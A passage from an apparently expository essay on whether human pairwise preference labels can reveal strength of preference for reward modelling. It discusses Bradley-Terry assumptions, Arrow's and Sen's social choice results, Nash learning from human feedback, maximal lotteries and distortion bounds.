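Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data very similarly. Either model will therefore usually do for predicting choices, but data will seldom settle whether the last difference is 6.3 or 4.6 times the first. One could test the curves with a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C 90.0% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 91.1%. The comparison of A with C would need nearly 3,000 repeats for that gap to reach two standard errors.

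Whitfill and Slocum offer a different test, observing that the amounts people say they would pay for improvements don't follow a logistic distribution. But the Bradley-Terry model requires only the noise in choices to be logistic, and differences in utility can follow any distribution across pairs.

Defenders have a good reply to the problem of the unknown curve if every pair shares one curve that always rises with the difference in utility. Two pairs with the same choice frequency must then have the same difference in utility, whatever the curve's exact shape. With enough closely spaced responses, one could construct a utility scale from equal steps. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) develops statistical methods for paired comparisons that leave the distribution of the noise unspecified.

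This reply still assumes that choices depend on the difference between utilities, which Zhao and colleagues question. In the formula P = w / (w + w′), utility is usually the logarithm of w. They consider what they call a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, where utility is w itself, so the odds of a choice equal the ratio of the utilities.

No set of choices between responses can distinguish the two readings, because both give the same probabilities. If three responses have worths of 1, 3 and 9, the middle one is halfway between the worst and the best on the logarithmic reading, but only a quarter of the way up if worth is utility. Ramsey's gambles could settle the question for a given prompt.

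The difference between the two readings matters more across prompts. Multiplying all the worths on a prompt by 100 leaves the choices unchanged. On the logarithmic reading, this adds the same amount to every utility, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. On the ratio reading, it makes every improvement on that prompt 100 times as valuable. A medical prompt with utilities of 100 and 50 and a spelling prompt with utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 both produce a 2-to-1 split, so we can't recover either prompt's scale from the choices.

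Zhao and colleagues' theorem shows how bad the result can be. It has the same form as their theorem for error-free rankings, but the guaranteed worst-case ratio grows in proportion to m, the number of strategies, rather than to √m.

An example shows where the factor of m comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and 100 equally common groups of prompts that the model can't tell apart. A different strategy is best for each group, and it is a million times as good as the others. The choices reveal those ratios, but not which groups matter. Any policy must use at least one group's best strategy 1% of the time or less. If only that group matters, the policy gets about a hundredth of the utility it could have had.

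The earlier bound holds even when the utilities on each prompt must add up to 1, which gives all prompts a similar scale. The new bound drops that restriction, so its larger factor doesn't mean that noise has made the data less informative.

The bags of flour support the ratio reading, because most people can feel a difference of 100 grams between bags of 200 and 300 grams but not between bags of 5 and 5.1 kilograms. But the ratio reading needs a natural zero and can't represent a response that is worse than nothing, which is a serious limitation when some responses are dangerous. The theorem shows only that whether choices reveal strength depends on an assumption that choices can't test.

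### When both choices are obvious

Even if the logistic curve is right, Whitfill and Slocum's spelling fix and medical fix are still a problem, because each wins nearly every time. At the top of the curve, large differences in utility make very small differences in frequency, an effect called saturation.

The table's last column shows the information in one label, calculated with a formula from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026). With b = 1, the formula is P(1 − P), which is greatest for an even split and shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes certain. Deciding whether a response wins 99% or 99.9% of the time takes about 700 repeats for an error rate of around 3% each way. Measuring how far ahead it is takes thousands. After 4,000 repeats, the estimated lead for the 99.9% pair is 6.9, still give or take 0.5.

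The differences that worry Whitfill and Slocum are far larger. In their example, the medical fix is worth 500 times as much as a spelling fix. If the spelling fix wins 99% of the time, the medical fix should have log-odds of about 2,300, and annotators would pick the dangerous answer about once in 10^998 attempts. Real annotators sometimes click the wrong button. If they do so on one pair in 200, no response can win more than 99.5% of the time, and once preferences are strong enough to reach that limit, the frequencies measure only the rate of misclicks.

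A developer can get around moderate saturation by using intermediate responses. To measure a difference of 6.9, she could find five responses spaced evenly between the two and compare neighbours. The preferred response in each pair would be chosen 76% of the time, and about 130 repeats per pair, or 800 in total, would match the precision of 4,000 direct comparisons. For the medical fix, she would need around 2,000 steps and a series of medical answers, each very slightly more dangerous than the last.

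### Equal noise on every prompt

Thurstone already saw that equal choice frequencies can hide unequal distances. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, considers three specimens, A, B and C, whose perceived excellence varies by different amounts. B's standard deviation is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B's average is one of A's standard deviations above A's average, and C's average is one of B's standard deviations above B's. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, even though the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B.

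The same thing can happen between prompts. Suppose a response contains a dosage error that only a pharmacist would notice, so annotators prefer the correct version 55% of the time. On another prompt, they prefer the version without a glaring typo 95% of the time. The log-odds are 0.20 and 2.94, so a reward model would penalize the typo about 15 times as much as the dosage error. Within each prompt, the better response still gets the higher score, but the two prompts' scores are in different units, and the uniqueness theorem requires the same unit for every prompt.

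Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both kinds produce splits near 50–50. Thurstone claimed to measure only perception. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he wrote that qualities with no physical measure have no objective standard of a correct judgement, and that his proportions are merely proportions of similar judgements. His scale would place a wrong dose that looks right near the right dose.

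In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

habit + b · Δ,

where both b and habit can differ from pair to pair. Here b represents the attention that the annotator gives to what matters, and habit is a lean towards one response for reasons such as its format or position. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three parts. A 75% choice has log-odds of 1.10. It could come from a difference of 1.10 with b = 1 and no habit, or from a difference of 11 with b = 0.1. It could also come from annotators who like bullet points choosing between two equally good responses. Whatever utilities someone proposes, some set of habits makes them fit the data perfectly.

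Ruling out habits still leaves only ordinal information if attention can vary freely, because any utilities that put each compared pair in the order the majority chose will fit the choice frequencies. This holds even when the developer knows those frequencies exactly. Xing adds that more labels, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior can't solve the problem by themselves.

Uneven attention can even make a reward model rank options in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to spot when B is next to it. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but if the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so Bradley-Terry training ranks B first.

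The value of b can differ a lot from person to person. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences are known. Estimates of b ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a difference of one step, the least sharp participant would be right 61% of the time and the sharpest 94%. This experiment compared people on a visual task. The value of b probably also differs between chatbot prompts, such as a question about drug doses and a request for a limerick, but nobody seems to have measured it across prompts in the same way.

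### Checking for cycles

Some kinds of uneven noise can be detected from the choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In Xing's example, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no set of scores can reproduce the choices.

Xing ran this check on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes covering 74 pairs of language models, after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. Loops that fail to cancel made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but p rises to 0.06 when ties count as half a win. Pooling voters with different tastes can also create such loops. Defenders can fairly say that the misfit is small and that a single set of scores describes most of the pattern in these votes.

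But the check can't detect differences in b between prompts, the problem that matters most for choosing between models. If b is 0.1 for every pair on one prompt and 2 for every pair on another, the log-odds still cancel around every loop within each prompt, and there are no loops between prompts. The usual dataset has only two responses per prompt, so it has no loops at all.

### One label per pair

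The argument so far assumes that the developer knows the choice frequencies. Usually she has only one label for each pair, so every response has won either all or none of its comparisons. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. A response that always wins gets an infinite score. If a reward model could score each response separately, one label per pair would push the difference in scores within every pair towards infinity.

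In Xing's bar experiment, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

Repeated labels are the obvious remedy, and Wang and colleagues build their method on them. Repeating labels makes the frequencies observable and the scores finite, but it doesn't separate b from the difference in utility, because b is the same for every repeat. If the repeats come from different annotators, a 70–30 split may also reflect two groups with firm but opposite tastes.

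In practice, reward models assign finite scores because they are neural networks, which tend to give similar responses similar scores. If annotators prefer the slightly more concise response in 60% of hundreds of pairs, the network learns a small advantage for concision. It has combined single labels on similar pairs into something like a frequency. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that ordinary training picks up some strength of preference this way, without anyone recording it.

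They tested this on artificial data with known utilities, by correlating the sizes of the learned differences with the sizes of the true ones. For ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the correlation was clearly above zero in all their conditions, including one in which the simulated choices contained no errors. In that condition, the strength must have come from the assumption, built into the network, that utility varies smoothly with the features of a response, because there was no noise to reveal it. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that strength learned this way may be weak and unreliable, and find that adding simulated response times improves it.

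Shared structure across prompts is probably the defenders' best argument, and it doesn't depend on annotators making mistakes. Suppose a response's value depends on its accuracy and spelling, with the same weights on every prompt. When one response is more accurate and the other is better spelled, the annotator's choice gives some information about how much accuracy matters relative to spelling. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem doesn't apply here because its proof lets the developer value each prompt independently of the others.

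Shen, Wu and colleagues put this idea into practice in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026). They estimated how much weight a user gives to each of 16 to 29 qualities of a text, then blended specialised models in those proportions. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 separates them from b. They also rescaled the differences within each pair so that the largest was always 1, so the weights reflect which qualities win out over others, not the overall size of the differences. After 100 choices by each simulated user, the blend beat an equal mixture in 92% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77% on image captions and 64% on stories. The judges were the same language models that simulated the users, so the test shows that the method can follow consistent preferences, but not that human preferences have this structure.

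The data also have to contain the right contrasts. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that whether choices determine the weights depends jointly on the features, the constraints and the comparison graph. If the safer response is also the longer one in every pair, no number of labels will reveal whether annotators value safety or length. A developer can fix this by collecting pairs in which the safer response is not the longer one.

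She can't fix the problem of stakes in the same way. A wrong number may be fatal in an answer about doses and trivial in a limerick. If the features record only that the response contains a wrong number, the reward model will give both errors the same weight. If the network learns its own features, it can scale them up or down by any amount on a given prompt and still fit every error-free label. The resulting scale depends on the network's architecture and its training on other prompts. It may be sensible, since pretrained models contain the information that doses matter more than limericks, but annotators haven't confirmed it.

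Zhao and colleagues point out that a little cardinal data would help a lot. They use a result from voting theory to show that distortion stays below a constant if the developer can ask a number of cardinal questions proportional to log² m. These questions could be as simple as asking which responses are especially poor.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* establishes how fast neural reward models converge under Bradley-Terry assumptions. But it also proposes a less demanding goal, order consistency, which requires only that a reward model rank responses correctly. A model that does this can still pick the best of several drafts for the same prompt.

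## The view that alignment can do without strength of preference

A developer who had perfectly measured the strength of every annotator's preferences would still have to decide how much weight to give each annotator. Economists have doubted for almost a century that any measurement can determine these weights, and many concluded that a theory of group choice should use only rankings.

### Comparing one person with another

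Suppose two annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should open its replies with a joke. Having them choose between gambles could measure the strength of each annotator's preference on their own scale, but it wouldn't show which annotator cares more.

Lionel Robbins, a British economist, made this problem famous in the 1930s. He thought that saying one person gains more than another loses is a value judgement, which no observation can confirm. A writer for Mises Wire, a site of the Austrian school of economics, points out that Robbins never called such comparisons meaningless, though economists often credit him with that stronger claim. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

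According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. He saw no meaningful use for strength of preference in a group decision, even if someone could measure it, so he asked what a group could do with rankings alone.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a procedure that turns everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

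- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.

He proved that no procedure meets all five when there are at least two people and three options.

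Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, and the Borda count fails because it violates independence. Suppose one person ranks four responses A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place, three for second and so on, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first person moves B to the bottom, all three still rank A against B as before, but B falls to 9 points and A wins. Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, so it violates independence too. Whether A scores above B can depend on what annotators think of C and D.

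The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces a ranking without cycles if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that person's favourite. The 2025 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm but prefers hot to cold. Warm wins because it is the favourite of the bear in the middle. Annotators who disagree only about how long a reply should be might fit this pattern, in which case majority voting can rank the replies without information about how strongly they feel. If they disagree about length, tone and politics at once, majority voting can produce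 cycles.

### Strength and comparability are separate

Arrow's impossibility result concerns procedures that use no information about strength of preference. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when each person's preferences are given on a full interval scale, with their own zero and unit.

Under independence, the group's ranking of A against B can use only the two numbers that each person assigns to A and B. Suppose someone assigns them 10 and 0. An interval scale permits the change x′ = 0.01x + 0.9, which turns those numbers into 1 and 0.9. A strong preference and a weak one therefore give the same information, which is only the order, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

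A third response, C, could give the numbers meaning, since the gap between A and B might be half the gap between A and C, but independence rules out using C this way. A developer could drop independence and set each person's worst response to 0 and best to 1. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a fairness problem with such a rule, which treats a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets their favourite. Similarly, a chatbot user who barely notices the difference between two replies would count as much as one whose medical treatment depends on it.

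Comparability can help even without strength. The table shows what different kinds of information permit.

| Information about each person | Comparison between people | A rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Order | None | None |
| Strength | None | None |
| Order | Who is better off | Pick the option whose worst-off person is best off |
| Order, plus a shared zero | Who is above or below zero | Pick the option that leaves the fewest people below zero |
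| Strength | Whose gain is larger | Pick the option with the highest total utility |

Grades offer another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. If people grade each response as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, a developer can rank the responses by their median grade and meet all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Grades are still ordinal, since nobody has to say whether the step from poor to acceptable equals the step from good to excellent. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem did not cover this possibility. The method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if one annotator's "good" is another's "acceptable", the grades may contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of the impossibility returns. The same would apply to Likert ratings.

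John Harsanyi reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use his theorem to justify adding up utilities. Suppose the individuals and the group all rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

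W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Sen's because it concerns one fixed set of preferences. Independence restricts how the group's ranking can change from one set of preferences to another, but Harsanyi's weights may change whenever the preferences do. His conditions also don't determine the weights. If the joke raises one annotator's utility by 10 on her scale and lowers the other's by 1 on his, including it ranks higher with equal weights, and leaving it out ranks higher with weights of 1 and 20. Both sets of weights satisfy the conditions. Someone has to choose between them, and that choice is the comparison between people that Robbins called a value judgement.

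Both views that rely on strength of preference therefore need a further assumption when people disagree. Dollar amounts can be compared across annotators only if a dollar means as much to a rich annotator as to a poor one. Choice frequencies don't separate b, which measures how consistently a person chooses, from utility, so each person's scores are on a different scale. Adding up scores in Xing's bar experiment would give the most consistent participant six times the weight of the least consistent one for the same difference.

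The economists' doubt is a much weaker reply to Whitfill and Slocum's central argument, which concerns a single developer weighing one prompt against another. She can compare her own gains without knowing what goes on in other people's minds.

### When a correct ranking is enough

A more practical case for order alone starts from what developers do with a reward model. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton call a reward model order-consistent if, for any two prompt-response pairs, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true utility. Its scores r̂ are then some strictly increasing function h of the true ones:

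r̂(x, y) = h(r(x, y)).

A developer who draws several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same response whatever h is. The paper compares this to image classifiers, which are often badly overconfident but still useful because their answers are right.

This goal requires weaker assumptions than the Bradley-Terry model does. Sun, Shen and Ton assume that annotators are more accurate when the gap in utility is larger, but accuracy can follow any rising curve, so uncertainty about the curve's shape no longer matters. A developer can also train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won or lost its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. This amounts to estimating each response's Borda score. Sun, Shen and Ton tested such classifiers against Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models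 and two datasets, and found them an effective alternative.

The paper's experiments are better evidence than its theorem, which gives only a loose guarantee. If a reward model agrees with 99.5% of the labels, and annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair, the theorem guarantees the correct order on only about 70% of pairs. But in the paper's illustrations of annotation quality, only 67% to 84% of labels are correct.

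The larger limitation is that a reward model can rank responses correctly, across prompts as well as within them, and still lead the developer to make the wrong trade-off. Sun, Shen and Ton write that a monotone change to the rewards doesn't affect the result of optimisation. This is true when the developer can give every prompt its top-scoring response, but not when the developer must choose between Whitfill and Slocum's two models. If the true utility is 100 for the correct medical answer, 0.2 for each better-styled response and 0 for the alternatives, an order-consistent reward model could score these 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Model A then totals 0.3 and model B 0.4, so the developer picks model B, which makes the medical error.

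Order consistency also assumes that a true order exists. Sun, Shen and Ton assume that every response has one true utility and that annotators' judgments differ from it because of personal bias. If annotators want different things, there may be no single ranking to recover.

### Alignment as a two-player game

When people disagree, a developer can optimise their pairwise preferences directly. The majority margin of response y over response y′ is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer y′. Suppose two players each pick a response, possibly at random, without seeing the other's pick. The first player's payoff is the margin of her response over her opponent's, and the opponent's payoff is the negative of that. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that gives a player an average payoff of at least zero, whatever the opponent does.

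The three-person cycle from the first section makes a good example. Majorities of 2 to 1 prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so every margin is 1/3 or −1/3. If a player picks the responses with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, her average payoff is

- (p_C − p_B)/3 against A,
- (p_A − p_C)/3 against B,
- (p_B − p_A)/3 against C.

These three payoffs always add up to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one is negative, and the opponent can pick that response and win. All three are zero only if the probabilities are equal, so the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

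Larger majorities change the proportions. Suppose four people rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The maximal lottery picks C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, because C is the only response that beats A. The Borda rule chooses A, which wins 60% of its comparisons because of its large victory over B.

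If a response beats every other response, the maximal lottery always picks it. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of a response don't distort the lottery, though a near copy can, no matter how close it is.

Nash learning from human feedback plays the same game with whole policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from π to a response from π′, averaged over prompts. NLHF looks for

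π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)],

the policy with the best result against its toughest rival. A policy always ties with an exact copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than half the wins, and the NLHF policy guarantees half. For one prompt with a short list of possible responses and no KL penalty, it is the maximal lottery. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so developers train it by self-play, against opponents built from its own versions. In practice they also charge each player λ times its KL divergence from the starting model. This modified game has exactly one equilibrium.

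The probabilities in this objective measure how many people hold a preference, not how strongly they hold it. The objective also counts prompts without regard to how much is at stake in each. If Whitfill and Slocum's models A and B were the only ones available, B would win on two of the three prompts, so NLHF would choose it. NLHF avoids reducing people's disagreements to one score, but it does not account for unequal stakes.

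### Do preferences really cycle?

A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent a cycle, so an NLHF developer needs a preference model that can. One such model, the General Preference Model (2025), represents each response as a list of numbers and calculates the preference between two responses from both lists, so that swapping the responses reverses the preference. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, at any fixed list length, there are cycles for which this design can't also represent a response that beats every member of the cycle.

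Their remedy is to split the log-odds of a choice into two parts:

log-odds = r(y) − r(y′) + cyclic term.

The first part is an ordinary Bradley-Terry score difference. In the three-person cycle, the scores are equal, so the cyclic term accounts for all of the log-odds of 0.69 for each win. A response that everyone prefers to all three can have a higher score.

This model, built on Gemma-2B, improved on the earlier designs by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks the right response. Huang and colleagues then trained a policy by self-play, starting with the score part and gradually adding the cyclic part. The policy won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard. Both rates were higher than those of policies they trained with the earlier methods. Huang and colleagues count at least eight other methods that followed NLHF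 in training directly on pairwise preferences.

The gains don't establish that human preferences cycle much. The new model did particularly well on RewardBench 2 questions with several acceptable answers, which suggests that some of the benefit came from handling ties. Xing checked Chatbot Arena votes and found only slightly more inconsistency around loops than chance would produce. Those votes compare whole language models, and cycles among individual responses could be more common. On present evidence, though, cycles are a minor reason to prefer NLHF, and its treatment of ordinary disagreement matters more. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user gives one comparison, NLHF has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average utility.

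### Weak majorities and strong minorities

One objection is that a majority that hardly cares can override a minority that cares a great deal. In the first section's five-person example, A beats both rivals, so NLHF picks it. In the first set of utilities, each of the three people in the majority gains only 0.1 from A instead of B, while each of the two in the minority loses 1.

Noise in people's choices reduces this problem. If all five choose by the Bradley-Terry model with b = 1, members of the majority pick A over B only 52% of the time, and members of the minority pick B 73% of the time. B then wins 58% of comparisons, and NLHF chooses B. A wins only if b is above about 16. But this result assumes that everyone has the same b, which is again a comparison between people.

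Someone who defends using only the order of preferences can also accept the result. Elections give a voter who barely prefers one candidate the same vote as a voter who is desperate for the other to win, and few people regard this as a measurement error. Equal votes are a rule about how much say each person has. A developer who adopts this rule openly doesn't need to claim that it maximises average utility.

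Equal votes also protect against exaggeration. Suppose a developer in the five-person example asked for utilities from 0 to 1 and added them up. Honest answers would give A a total of 3 and B a total of 4.7. If two members of the majority claimed that B was worth 0 to them instead of 0.9, B's total would fall to 2.9 and A would win. If the scale had no upper limit, as with hypothetical dollar amounts, one annotator could decide the result by entering a large enough number. In a vote between A and B, members of the majority already vote for A and can't add to its total by exaggerating.

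Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a version of this for alignment. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the deployed model chooses between two responses to each query. If the alignment procedure uses only which response each person prefers for each query, and extra support never hurts a response, nobody can gain by misreporting. One such procedure picks a person at random for each query and follows that person's preference. Ordinary RLHF on pooled labels approaches procedures of this kind as people's choices become free of error, provided the training queries match those in deployment.

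This protection can greatly reduce total utility. In the same setting, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following a random person can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. This happens in the case critics describe, where a few people feel very strongly and almost everyone else leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the procedure lost only a limited share of utility in them. On the kidney and food questions, people mostly agreed about the direction and differed in strength.

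That evidence is reassuring, but it rests on a debatable measure. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated strength of preference by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, so a person who answers erratically appears to care less. A minority with strong feelings and inconsistent answers would be hard to detect in these data.

Voting doesn't prevent every kind of lie either. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking under any rule that always picks a single winner, can pick at least three different options and has no dictator. In the Borda example above, the first person prefers A and can make A win by moving B to the bottom of her ranking. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. An RLHF annotator could try the same tactic by voting against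 a strong rival to her favorite response whenever it appears beside a weak one.

Maximal lotteries have the same weakness. In the three-person cycle, suppose the person who ranks the responses A, B, C claims to prefer B to A. B then beats both A and C by 2 to 1, so she gets B for certain instead of a one-third chance of each response. If her utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0, the lie raises her expected utility from 0.63 to 0.9.

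Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that strategic voting can be beneficial, and the example supports this. If the other two people each value their middle option halfway between their best and worst, the lie raises the three people's total expected utility from 1.63 to 1.9. The liar gave up her favourite because she liked B almost as much, so her vote conveyed some information about strength of preference that an honest ranking would have left out. She could do this only because she knew how the others would vote. Annotators rarely know that, but those who report strengths can tell which way to exaggerate without it.

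## How much average utility is lost when people disagree

Equal votes limit what annotators can gain by exaggerating, but they can leave people worse off on average. How much worse depends on how people's tastes differ and how consistently they choose.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users value response A at 0.5 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.40 against 0.30. Everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with b = 10. A member of the majority picks A 99.3% of the time, and a member of the minority almost never does, so A's share of the votes is

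0.6 × 0.993 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 59.6%.

A developer who goes by the vote picks A and gives up a quarter of the average utility she could have had.

With b = 1, the same users would choose B. The majority would pick A only 62% of the time and the minority would pick B 73% of the time, so A would get 48% of the votes. A wins once b rises above about 2.6. The logistic curve is almost straight for small differences, so a preference twice as strong moves the vote about twice as far. At b = 10, the curve is almost flat beyond a difference of 0.5, so users who gain 0.5 from their preferred option vote for it almost as reliably as users who gain 1.

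The developer couldn't tell from the labels that anything was wrong. If every user valued A just 0.039 above B, A would also win 59.6% of the votes, and it would then be the right choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that populations with the same labels but different best responses exist for any choice curve that isn't a straight line, even with two responses and unlimited labels. Knowing b exactly doesn't help, because the developer sees only the average of many different users' choice probabilities.

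### The voting rule inside reward training

Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, and the proof is short. Fix a prompt, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of choices that favour y over z. With unlimited data, training minimises

Loss = −E[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))],

where the average is over randomly drawn pairs. If the reward model can give each response any score, the slope of the loss with respect to every score must be zero at the minimum. The slope with respect to r(y) is the probability of drawing y, multiplied by

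E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

where E_z averages over randomly drawn rivals z. Setting this to zero gives

E_z[P(y ≻ z)] = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the share of comparisons that the fitted model predicts y will win. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score always gets the higher reward.

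The proof doesn't assume that people agree or that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to Zermelo, who assumed that results followed the model. They credit Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues with a more general form from 2009.

If a developer first reduces the labels on each pair to a majority vote, every P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0, and a response's Borda score becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority vote. Ranking responses by this share is called the Copeland rule. In the first section's five-person example, ordinary training puts B first, while training on majority labels puts A first. Each choice is right for only one of the example's two sets of utilities.

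### Rankings without errors

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much average utility a voting rule can lose by using only rankings. In the classical setting, people rank m options without mistakes, and researchers usually assume that each person's utilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. Without some restriction on utilities, some voters may care a great deal and others not at all. Every rule can then lose a factor proportional to m, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) notes that picking an option at random does no worse.

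Large losses remain possible. Suppose ten equal groups of users each have a different favourite among eleven responses, and everyone ranks the eleventh response, X, second. Each user's utilities sum to 1. A rule that picks X may yield no utility, since users may value only their favourites. If the rule picks one group's favourite instead, that group may value all eleven responses equally, while everyone else divides their utility evenly between their own favourite and X. The chosen response then averages 0.009 and X averages 0.459, about 50 times as much. With 100 groups and 101 responses, the ratio is about 5,000.

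For rules that always pick a single winner, the worst-case ratio therefore grows at least as fast as m². Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) note in *Distortion in Online Voting* that plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first places, achieves that rate. Randomising can reduce the rate to √m. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2012 that no rule can guarantee a better rate, and Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) report in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that a more recent randomised rule achieves √m.

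A guarantee that weakens with every extra option is of little use for a chatbot, which has practically unlimited possible responses. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives guarantees that depend on the number of features, d, instead of the number of responses. In the model, each person puts weights on the features, and a response's utility to that person is the weighted sum of its features. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, as do each response's features.

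The best randomised rule then has a worst-case ratio of order √d, however many responses there are. For rules that always pick a single winner, the best worst-case ratio is between order d² and order d³. A developer can achieve d³ by finding the response that scores highest on each feature and holding a plurality vote among those responses. The value of these guarantees depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are 16 named qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, √d is 4, but if they are the 4,096 numbers in a language model's internal representation, √d is 64.

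### How noise limits the loss

Gölz and colleagues drop the assumption that people never make mistakes. Each user in their model has individual utilities, between 0 and 1, for the responses to one prompt. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry model with a shared b, and each gives a single comparison. The worst-case ratio then depends on b and no longer has to grow with the number of responses. No method can guarantee a ratio below

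K = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)).

K is 1.08 at b = 1, 2.07 at b = 4 and 5.0 at b = 10. For large b it is almost exactly b/2.

The loss comes from the bend in the logistic curve. If the curve were straight, the split of votes on each pair of responses would depend only on the difference in their average utility, and pooled votes would identify the best response. K measures the bend by dividing the curve's slope at zero, b/4, by σ(b) − ½, the slope of a straight line between the curve's points at utility differences of 0 and 1.

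To prove that this loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that splits evenly on every pair of responses. For example, with b = 10, 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group nearly always picks the special response and everyone else picks it 47.5% of the time, so the special response wins half of its comparisons. Every user is indifferent among the other responses, so those pairs split evenly too. The labels don't distinguish the special response, so when there are enough responses, a developer has almost no chance of finding it. Its average utility is 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of any other response.

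The loss can be nearly as large in less lopsided populations. Suppose 43% of users value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 57% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.2. Users' choices between any two responses still split evenly, but the special response is worth 3.8 times as much on average as any other.

NLHF never does worse than K. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

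σ(b(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (b/4) · u − (σ(b) − ½) · v.

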